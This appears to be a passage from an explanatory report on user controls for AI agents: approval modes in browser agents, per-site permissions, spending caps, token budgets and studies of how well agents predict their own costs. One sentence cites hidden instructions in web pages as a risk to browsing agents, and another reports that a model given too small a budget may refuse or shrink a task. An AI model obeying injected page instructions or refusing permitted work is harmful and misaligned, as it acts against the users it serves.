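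Wu and colleagues scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out cases where a participant wanted the assistant to ask again, which were more than half of the answers. The 85% figure therefore applies to cases where people had already made up their minds, and it doesn't show whether the system could recognise when a user would want it to ask.

Even so, the figures allow a rough comparison of inference with repeated asking. A system that decided 100 such requests itself would make about 15 mistakes. If it decided only the 26 it was most confident about and asked the user about the other 74, it would make between one and two. At ten seconds per answer, the user would spend about 12 minutes to avoid about 13 mistakes, so asking is worthwhile if an average mistake wastes more than 55 seconds. Sending a bank password to the wrong service would waste far more time than that,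 but withholding a film preference might waste none.

The system's accuracy varied by user, averaging 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one participant, who usually allowed sharing for travel and health but refused it for finance and shopping, it was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. A single setting also fits such users badly, so they may have to answer questions or write separate rules.

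An assistant that copies users' decisions also copies their mistakes. When participants wrongly thought that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. An assistant that learned from those answers would predict them correctly but share data that the tool didn't need.

### What browsing agents let users set

These differences between tasks matter especially in a web browser, where an agent can read, buy, post and delete in accounts the user has already logged into. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describe two agents that work this way. (The OpenAI guide dates from June 2026, and the Anthropic one from August.)

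| Control | Claude in Chrome | Codex in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set once for everything | Manual approval, automatic review, or no approvals | A switch that stops Codex from asking before it uses websites |
| Set for each site | Permission for one action or for all future actions | Permission for one chat or permanently; lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Needs consent each time | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information | Using the browser history |
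| Barred whatever the user chooses | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions, financial trades | Sites on the user's blocked list |

In Claude's newer side panel, automatic review is the default. If the user switches to another mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The permissions guide says Claude never pauses to ask in the mode without approvals, but it also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode. Because of this contradiction, users can't tell whether Claude would ask before entering their personal details into a form in that mode.

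Both agents organise their finer controls mainly by site, whereas the students' preferences depended on the action. A user who permanently allows her webmail site lets the agent look up an old message and send a new one. Claude still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information on such a site, but sending a message isn't on that list. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or to consider going back to manual approval, when Claude sends messages as them. The panel keeps whichever mode was used last, so a user who wants manual approval for an email has to remember to switch modes before it and switch back afterwards.

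The barred actions have the opposite problem. A user can't let Claude buy a train ticket, even a cheap one she has bought many times. Anthropic has good reason to be strict as long as web pages can carry hidden instructions for the agent, but one rule for all users can't reflect what each of them would accept.

OpenAI offers finer controls to companies. According to *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators can set separate rules for access, uploads and downloads on each site. They can also decide whether employees may save permanent approvals and whether automatic review may handle eligible actions. Employees can change the defaults but can't loosen a requirement.

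When an administrator writes detailed rules for many people, the effort per person is small. Two hours spent on rules for 200 employees comes to 0.6 minutes each, compared with the five minutes that the cost model assumes for one user to change one setting. But the administrator doesn't know how each employee feels about every site, so for employees the rules work like a more carefully chosen default.

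Administrators can also set whether an ordinary approval lasts for Codex's response to one message or for the whole conversation. A conversation-long approval saves the user from answering the same request repeatedly, and it expires before she moves on to a different kind of task. This reduces the drawbacks of applying one setting to many tasks, though she has to approve the site again in the next conversation.

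The set of actions that always need consent can shrink. In June, Codex did not offer permanent approval for browser history. According to the later Enterprise page, administrators can let employees save an approval across all websites for history, among other things.

OpenAI lets users save an approval for each desktop application, and advises them to be present when Codex changes payment, account or security settings. According to OpenAI, the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser could also run in a logged-out mode as of June 2026. In this mode, the agent cannot access the accounts the user is logged into, so one choice rules out a large class of harmful actions without anyone having to list them. When the agent does have access, it pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching.

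None of these guides reports how many people change a mode, save an approval or block a site. The high figures from Claude Code may not apply elsewhere, because programmers are used to configuring their tools and run the same few commands many times a day.

### How fine a setting should be

Pochampally and colleagues propose rules for each type of action, like the permissions on a phone. A user might tell the agent to always ask before it sends an email, never ask before it searches files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer. They also warn that with too many options, people may avoid the choice and settle for something too permissive or too strict.

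The cost model can illustrate this tension. If a user sets k rules instead of one, her loss per task is ks/n + rL, where r, the chance that the rules are wrong for a task, falls as k rises. All the values of r below except the first are invented, while s, n and L are the same as before (s = 5 minutes, n = 50 tasks, L = 10 minutes).

| Rules | Chance of a wrong fit (r) | Effort per task | Loss from wrong fits | Total |
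| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 min | 1.0 min | 1.1 min |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 min | 0.4 min | 0.8 min |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2.0 min | 0.2 min | 2.2 min |

Four rules are better than one for a person who writes them, but twenty take more time than they save. The share of users who bother also matters. If 30% of users would make a single choice, the average loss over all users is 2.43 minutes per task. Four rules do better only if at least 26% of users write all four. Replacing a simple control with a more exact one could therefore please the most careful users but leave users as a whole worse off. A product can avoid some of this loss by keeping the simple control and offering the detailed rules as an extra.

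Users spend much less effort if they can save their answers to prompts as rules. If saving an answer takes six seconds, twenty rules add only 0.04 minutes per task, and the total falls to 0.24 minutes. Both browsing agents build their lists of allowed sites this way.

But the rules users can save from the prompts mostly give the agent more permission. In Claude in Chrome, a user can permanently allow a site from the prompt, but "Decline" refuses only the current action. Neither guide describes a button for "allow this, but always ask before sending". A user who answers prompts quickly will therefore accumulate permissions over time, and has to open a separate settings page to revoke them.

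Automatic review also gives users fewer chances to make a rule. Someone who starts in that mode may see no prompt before the agent sends her first email, and may realise only then that she wanted to read it. The agent could show every user a preview of the first email and let them save a rule to keep or stop the previews. Most of the students would probably have kept them. Pochampally and colleagues have sketched an interface that combines previews with rules for each type of action, but have not yet tested whether it reduces delegation regret.

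## Spending caps and token budgets

A spending cap counts the total, so it can catch gradual expenses that rules about particular actions miss. For example, when the developer's agent reruns her tests, each run may cost a few cents and need no approval, but two hundred runs could cost more than the fix is worth.

### How the limits work

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, charges users in AI credits worth one cent each. Since June 2026 every plan has included a monthly allowance, and subscribers can set a budget for spending beyond it (GitHub, 2026). A paying user who runs out of credits can set such a budget or wait until the next month, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot frequently asked questions*.

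In July GitHub added a limit on the AI credits that a single session of Copilot's command-line agent can use. The limit also counts work by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), according to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026). If the user is present when the session reaches the limit, Copilot asks whether to raise it and then resumes where it stopped. An unattended run ends when it reaches the limit.

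GitHub calls this a soft cap because Copilot can count the cost of a response only after it arrives. GitHub recommends limits above 30 credits, since most model calls cost more than 20. If every call costs 25 credits, a session with a 30-credit limit will make a second call and stop at 50, two-thirds over the limit. With a 500-credit limit, the same calls could exceed the limit by at most 5%.

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owner can set monthly limits for everyone and, in many organisations, for individual members. When a member reaches the limit, Anthropic pauses their usage credits (which pay for use beyond the plan's allowance) for the rest of the month. Members who can't change the billing can send an administrator a request from Claude Code. On Enterprise plans, the administrator can review these requests through the API described in Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise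 Admin API reference guide*.

| Limit | What it covers | Who sets it | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot session limit | One session | User | Copilot asks whether to raise it; an unattended run ends |
| Copilot budget for extra credits | One month | User or administrator | Paid extra use stops |
| Claude spend limit, individual plans | Paid use beyond the plan | User | Claude Code asks whether to raise or remove it |
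| Claude spend limit, Team and Enterprise members | One month | Owner | Extra use pauses; the member can ask for more |
| Claude task budget | One task, over many requests | Developer | Claude tries to finish; it may overrun |

A monthly limit protects the payer but is a poor way to express a tradeoff on one task. A single investigation can use $180 of a $200 allowance. When the money runs out, the limit stops whichever task is running, even if it is worth more than all the earlier ones.

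The control in the last row of the table differs from the others because the model is shown the budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of the remaining tokens, which the model uses as it works to decide what to do first and when to wrap up. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", so a firm limit still requires a cap on output. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so they are available only to developers who call certain models directly.

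An enforced cap that the model can't see may cut it off halfway through an edit. A visible budget can avoid that, but it can also make the model give up too soon. If Claude gets the minimum budget of 20,000 tokens for a coding task that needs hours of work, it may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile. That budget affects only about one task in a hundred, so it guards against runaway work but does little to reflect how much the user wants to spend.

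A token budget also doesn't correspond closely to a dollar amount. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, and the provider bills for it each time, though at a lower price for text it has already processed. Anthropic's countdown counts each piece of text only once. This could leave out much of the bill, since *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the text agents read accounts for more of the cost of coding tasks than the text they write. A dollar limit is better for developers who want to control spending, and Anthropic allows one for a single session of the agents it hosts.

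### Longer tasks and parallel agents

The longer an agent works without supervision, the more it can spend before anyone notices. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study how people's work with Codex is changing. A language model read requests from a sample of people with individual accounts and estimated how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For tasks of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

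These shares could rise because people sent more requests, but that would explain the whole increase in eight-hour tasks only if the average user had sent about fourteen times as many. The estimates also measure how long a person would take to do each task, so they show that people hand over bigger jobs but not how much those jobs cost. An agent might finish an eight-hour job cheaply in twenty minutes.

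Users were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth. A spending cap is therefore most useful at the start, when users have seen the least of how the agent spends money.

People also run several agents at once. In the week before 11 June, about 36% of individual users and 33% of users in organisations had at least two Codex agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, 89% did, and 29% had five or more. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on 11 June, but for the top 1% of employees the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. OpenAI doesn't restrict its staff's use of Codex, so their figures are a poor guide to ordinary companies, but they do show how much work one person can start without a limit.

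A session limit protects users less as they run more sessions. Five sessions with a $5 limit each can cost $25 in total. Users therefore also need a limit on the total, which is why GitHub presents its session limit as an addition to overall budgets.

Most users will never need a spending cap or a token budget. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. On average, each of them therefore consumed roughly 17 times as many tokens as each of the other users. Among the most engaged users, 87% had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

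Because use is so concentrated, counting the users who set a cap can make caps look like a failure even when they cover most of the spending. If everyone in Cursor's top 10% set a cap and nobody else did, the share of users with one would be far below the cost model's 26% threshold, but the caps would cover nearly two-thirds of the tokens. Heavy use isn't necessarily waste, though, since the people who use the most tokens may also get the most from them.

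### Unexpected bills

In the best-known case of overspending, Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, according to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month and now considers requests to exceed that limit case by case. The limit is generous compared with Anthropic's estimate, cited in the same paper, that Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, so it should affect mainly Uber's heaviest users.

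Huang, Brookhart and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI spending, think reports of a general budget crisis are exaggerated and blame the famous cases on poor incentives. At Meta, for example, an employee built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used, and some had agents do hours of research just to climb the ranking. A cap would have limited Meta's bill, but it wouldn't have removed the incentive to waste tokens.

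Overspending also happens outside such cases, though it is usually moderate. In a survey of 101 technology leaders by the software company Retool, 43% had spent more on AI than planned, but only 7% had spent significantly more.

Individual users often have trouble understanding their bills. In *Token Usage*, a post on Cursor's forum, tylercasper reported that one request had used 40.2 million tokens, almost as many as the previous six hours of work combined. A reply suggested that most of them were probably for text the provider had already processed, so the request may have cost much less than the count implied. But tylercasper also complained of being unable to predict usage to within a factor of thirty, and someone who can't do that can't choose a sensible cap.

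Some companies have reduced their costs without limiting use. A software company with about 2,000 employees told *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, that changing the default model had cut costs by 30%. A travel company in the SemiAnalysis interviews changed its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, but employees can still choose Opus. Such a change may lower performance as well as cost. On Cursor's benchmark in November 2026, Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 50.0% at an average of $2.85 per task, while Sonnet 5.5 at high effort scored 43.8% at $1.41. A cheaper default saves money on every task, including those that were worth the higher price, whereas a cap affects only expensive tasks.

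### Who sets a cap

Most of the more than 50 companies that SemiAnalysis interviewed set a hard limit on employees' AI use. The limits range from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at the payments company Stripe. SemiAnalysis recruited some of the interviewees at a technology conference, so the companies may not be typical. There seem to be no figures on how many individuals who pay for their own agents set a cap, or how high they set it.

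Employers pay for most AI coding tools, and only about 15% of respondents to a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer mentioned cost. Employees who don't pay the bill have little reason to set a cap, while the administrator who sets one doesn't know whether a particular task is worth $5 or $50. Employees can explain what a task is worth when they request a higher limit, but the request is like a clarifying question sent to a busy third person, and they may wait hours for an answer.

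At the aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users spent their $250 in four days and at first had no way to ask for more. Elsewhere, employees save their allowance by drafting ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count towards it. This may be sensible, but the extra working time could cost the employer more than the tokens would have.

One cybersecurity company uses its spending limits only as a warning. It allows junior staff $800 a month and senior staff $1,600 to $4,000, and alerts the manager when someone exceeds their limit. The employee can keep working, and the manager can check whether the money was well spent. A warning suits valuable work with unpredictable costs, but it doesn't stop an agent from running all weekend before anyone reads the alert.

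### A pause at five dollars

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer gives an agent 100 tasks. Ninety are short and cost $1 each. The other ten would cost $20 each to finish. Five of those ten would each produce something worth $40 and five would produce nothing, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. For simplicity, the comparison includes the cost of the short tasks but not their value.

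| Policy | Cost of short tasks | Cost of long tasks | Value of long tasks | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $90 | $200 | $200 | −$90 |
| Hard stop at $5 | $90 | $50 | $0 | −$140 |
| Pause at $5, user continues the five good tasks | $90 | $125 | $200 | −$15 |

The hard stop does worst because the developer pays for the first quarter of every long task and none of them gets finished. The pause costs $75 less than having no cap because the developer stops five worthless tasks and saves $15 on each.

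She has to answer ten questions to get this saving, so the pause is better than no cap only if the questions cost her less than $75 in total, or $7.50 each. If her time is worth $60 an hour and each question takes two minutes, the ten questions cost $20 and she loses $35 overall, compared with $90 without a cap. Asking about all 100 tasks would cost $200 in time, far more than it could save. The cap helps here because it limits the questions to the ten tasks where asking might be worthwhile.

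The result also assumes that she always decides correctly. At the pause, the first $5 is already spent, and finishing costs another $15 for a chance of $40. She should continue if that chance is above 37.5%. Half the long tasks are good, so if she learns nothing new at the pause, her best choice is to continue all ten, and the questions only waste her time.

Suppose instead that she judges each task correctly with probability a. A correct stop saves $15, and a wrong stop loses $25 (the $40 result minus the $15 it would still have cost). Compared with no cap, the pause gains 75a − 125(1 − a) dollars, or 200a − 125. It helps only if she is right more than 62.5% of the time, or 72.5% once the questions cost $20. She probably can't judge that accurately from a message that reads "You have reached your limit", but she might if the agent summarizes what it has found, what it will try next and what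 that might cost.

A pause at $2 would save up to $90 on the bad tasks, but the agent would have less to show her than at $10, when a pause could save only $50. The right amount for a pause also depends on the model. In Cursor's figures, the average task cost $10.51 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.31 with Haiku 5.5, so a $5 pause would interrupt many ordinary Fable tasks but hardly any Haiku tasks.

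A hard stop can still be the right choice for unattended work. If only three of the ten long tasks were good, running all ten would cost $200 and produce $120, a loss of $80, while the hard stop would lose $50. With four good tasks, running all ten would lose $40 and be the better choice.

### Whether agents can manage a budget

If an agent could predict what a task would cost, it could tell the user before starting, and she might not need a cap. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found only weak to moderate correlations between agents' predictions of their token use and their actual use. A few tasks used far more tokens than the rest, and users most need warning about those. Other methods may predict better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can predict the cost of a new coding task. It also found that more careful instructions can substantially reduce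 token use on some tasks, so a clarifying question may save money as well as improve the result.

A model may exceed its budget even when the prompt states it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes earlier work in which a stated token budget cut token use by 68% with little loss of accuracy, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. The software around the model therefore has to enforce any limit that must not be exceeded.

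Agents can also fail to use the budget they have. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and limited how many times it could search the web and open pages. When they raised the limit from 30 to 100 uses of each tool, the average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent had no information about its remaining budget, and it often stopped because it had settled on an answer or reached an apparent dead end.

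Liu and colleagues then added a short guide to spending the budget and a running count of what remained. With a limit of 10, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents for the ordinary agent with a limit of 100. Across three models and three sets of questions, the additions raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The gains are small, and some may come from the guide rather than the count. But they suggest that an agent uses a budget better when it can see it than when the budget is only a hidden cut-off.

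An agent can't tell from the running count whether its task is still worth finishing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models' ability to judge this on block-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run in full, then replayed it to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model had to give a range for how much more budget the task would need or declare the task impossible.

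All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, in all four settings. On the software repairs, which are closest to the developer's problem, the predicted range included the actual cost 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible over 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually didn't predict failure until the last fifth of the run, when little money was left to save.

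Even these late warnings had some value. If the software had ended each run when the model first declared the task impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues calculated this from recorded runs and didn't count the tokens needed for the estimates, so the real saving would be smaller. Web research, where most runs were short, showed almost no saving.

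If these rates applied to the ten long tasks in the example, the agent would save $28 to $64 of the $100 it spends on worthless ones and lose $6 to $17 worth of good results, without asking any questions. The pause at $5 saves $55 after the cost of the questions, but only if the developer's judgement is perfect. A product could combine the two by pausing at $5 or when the agent expects to fail, whichever comes first. A false alarm would then take two minutes of the developer's time instead of losing a finished task, and the $5 limit would catch failures that the agent is too optimistic to predict.
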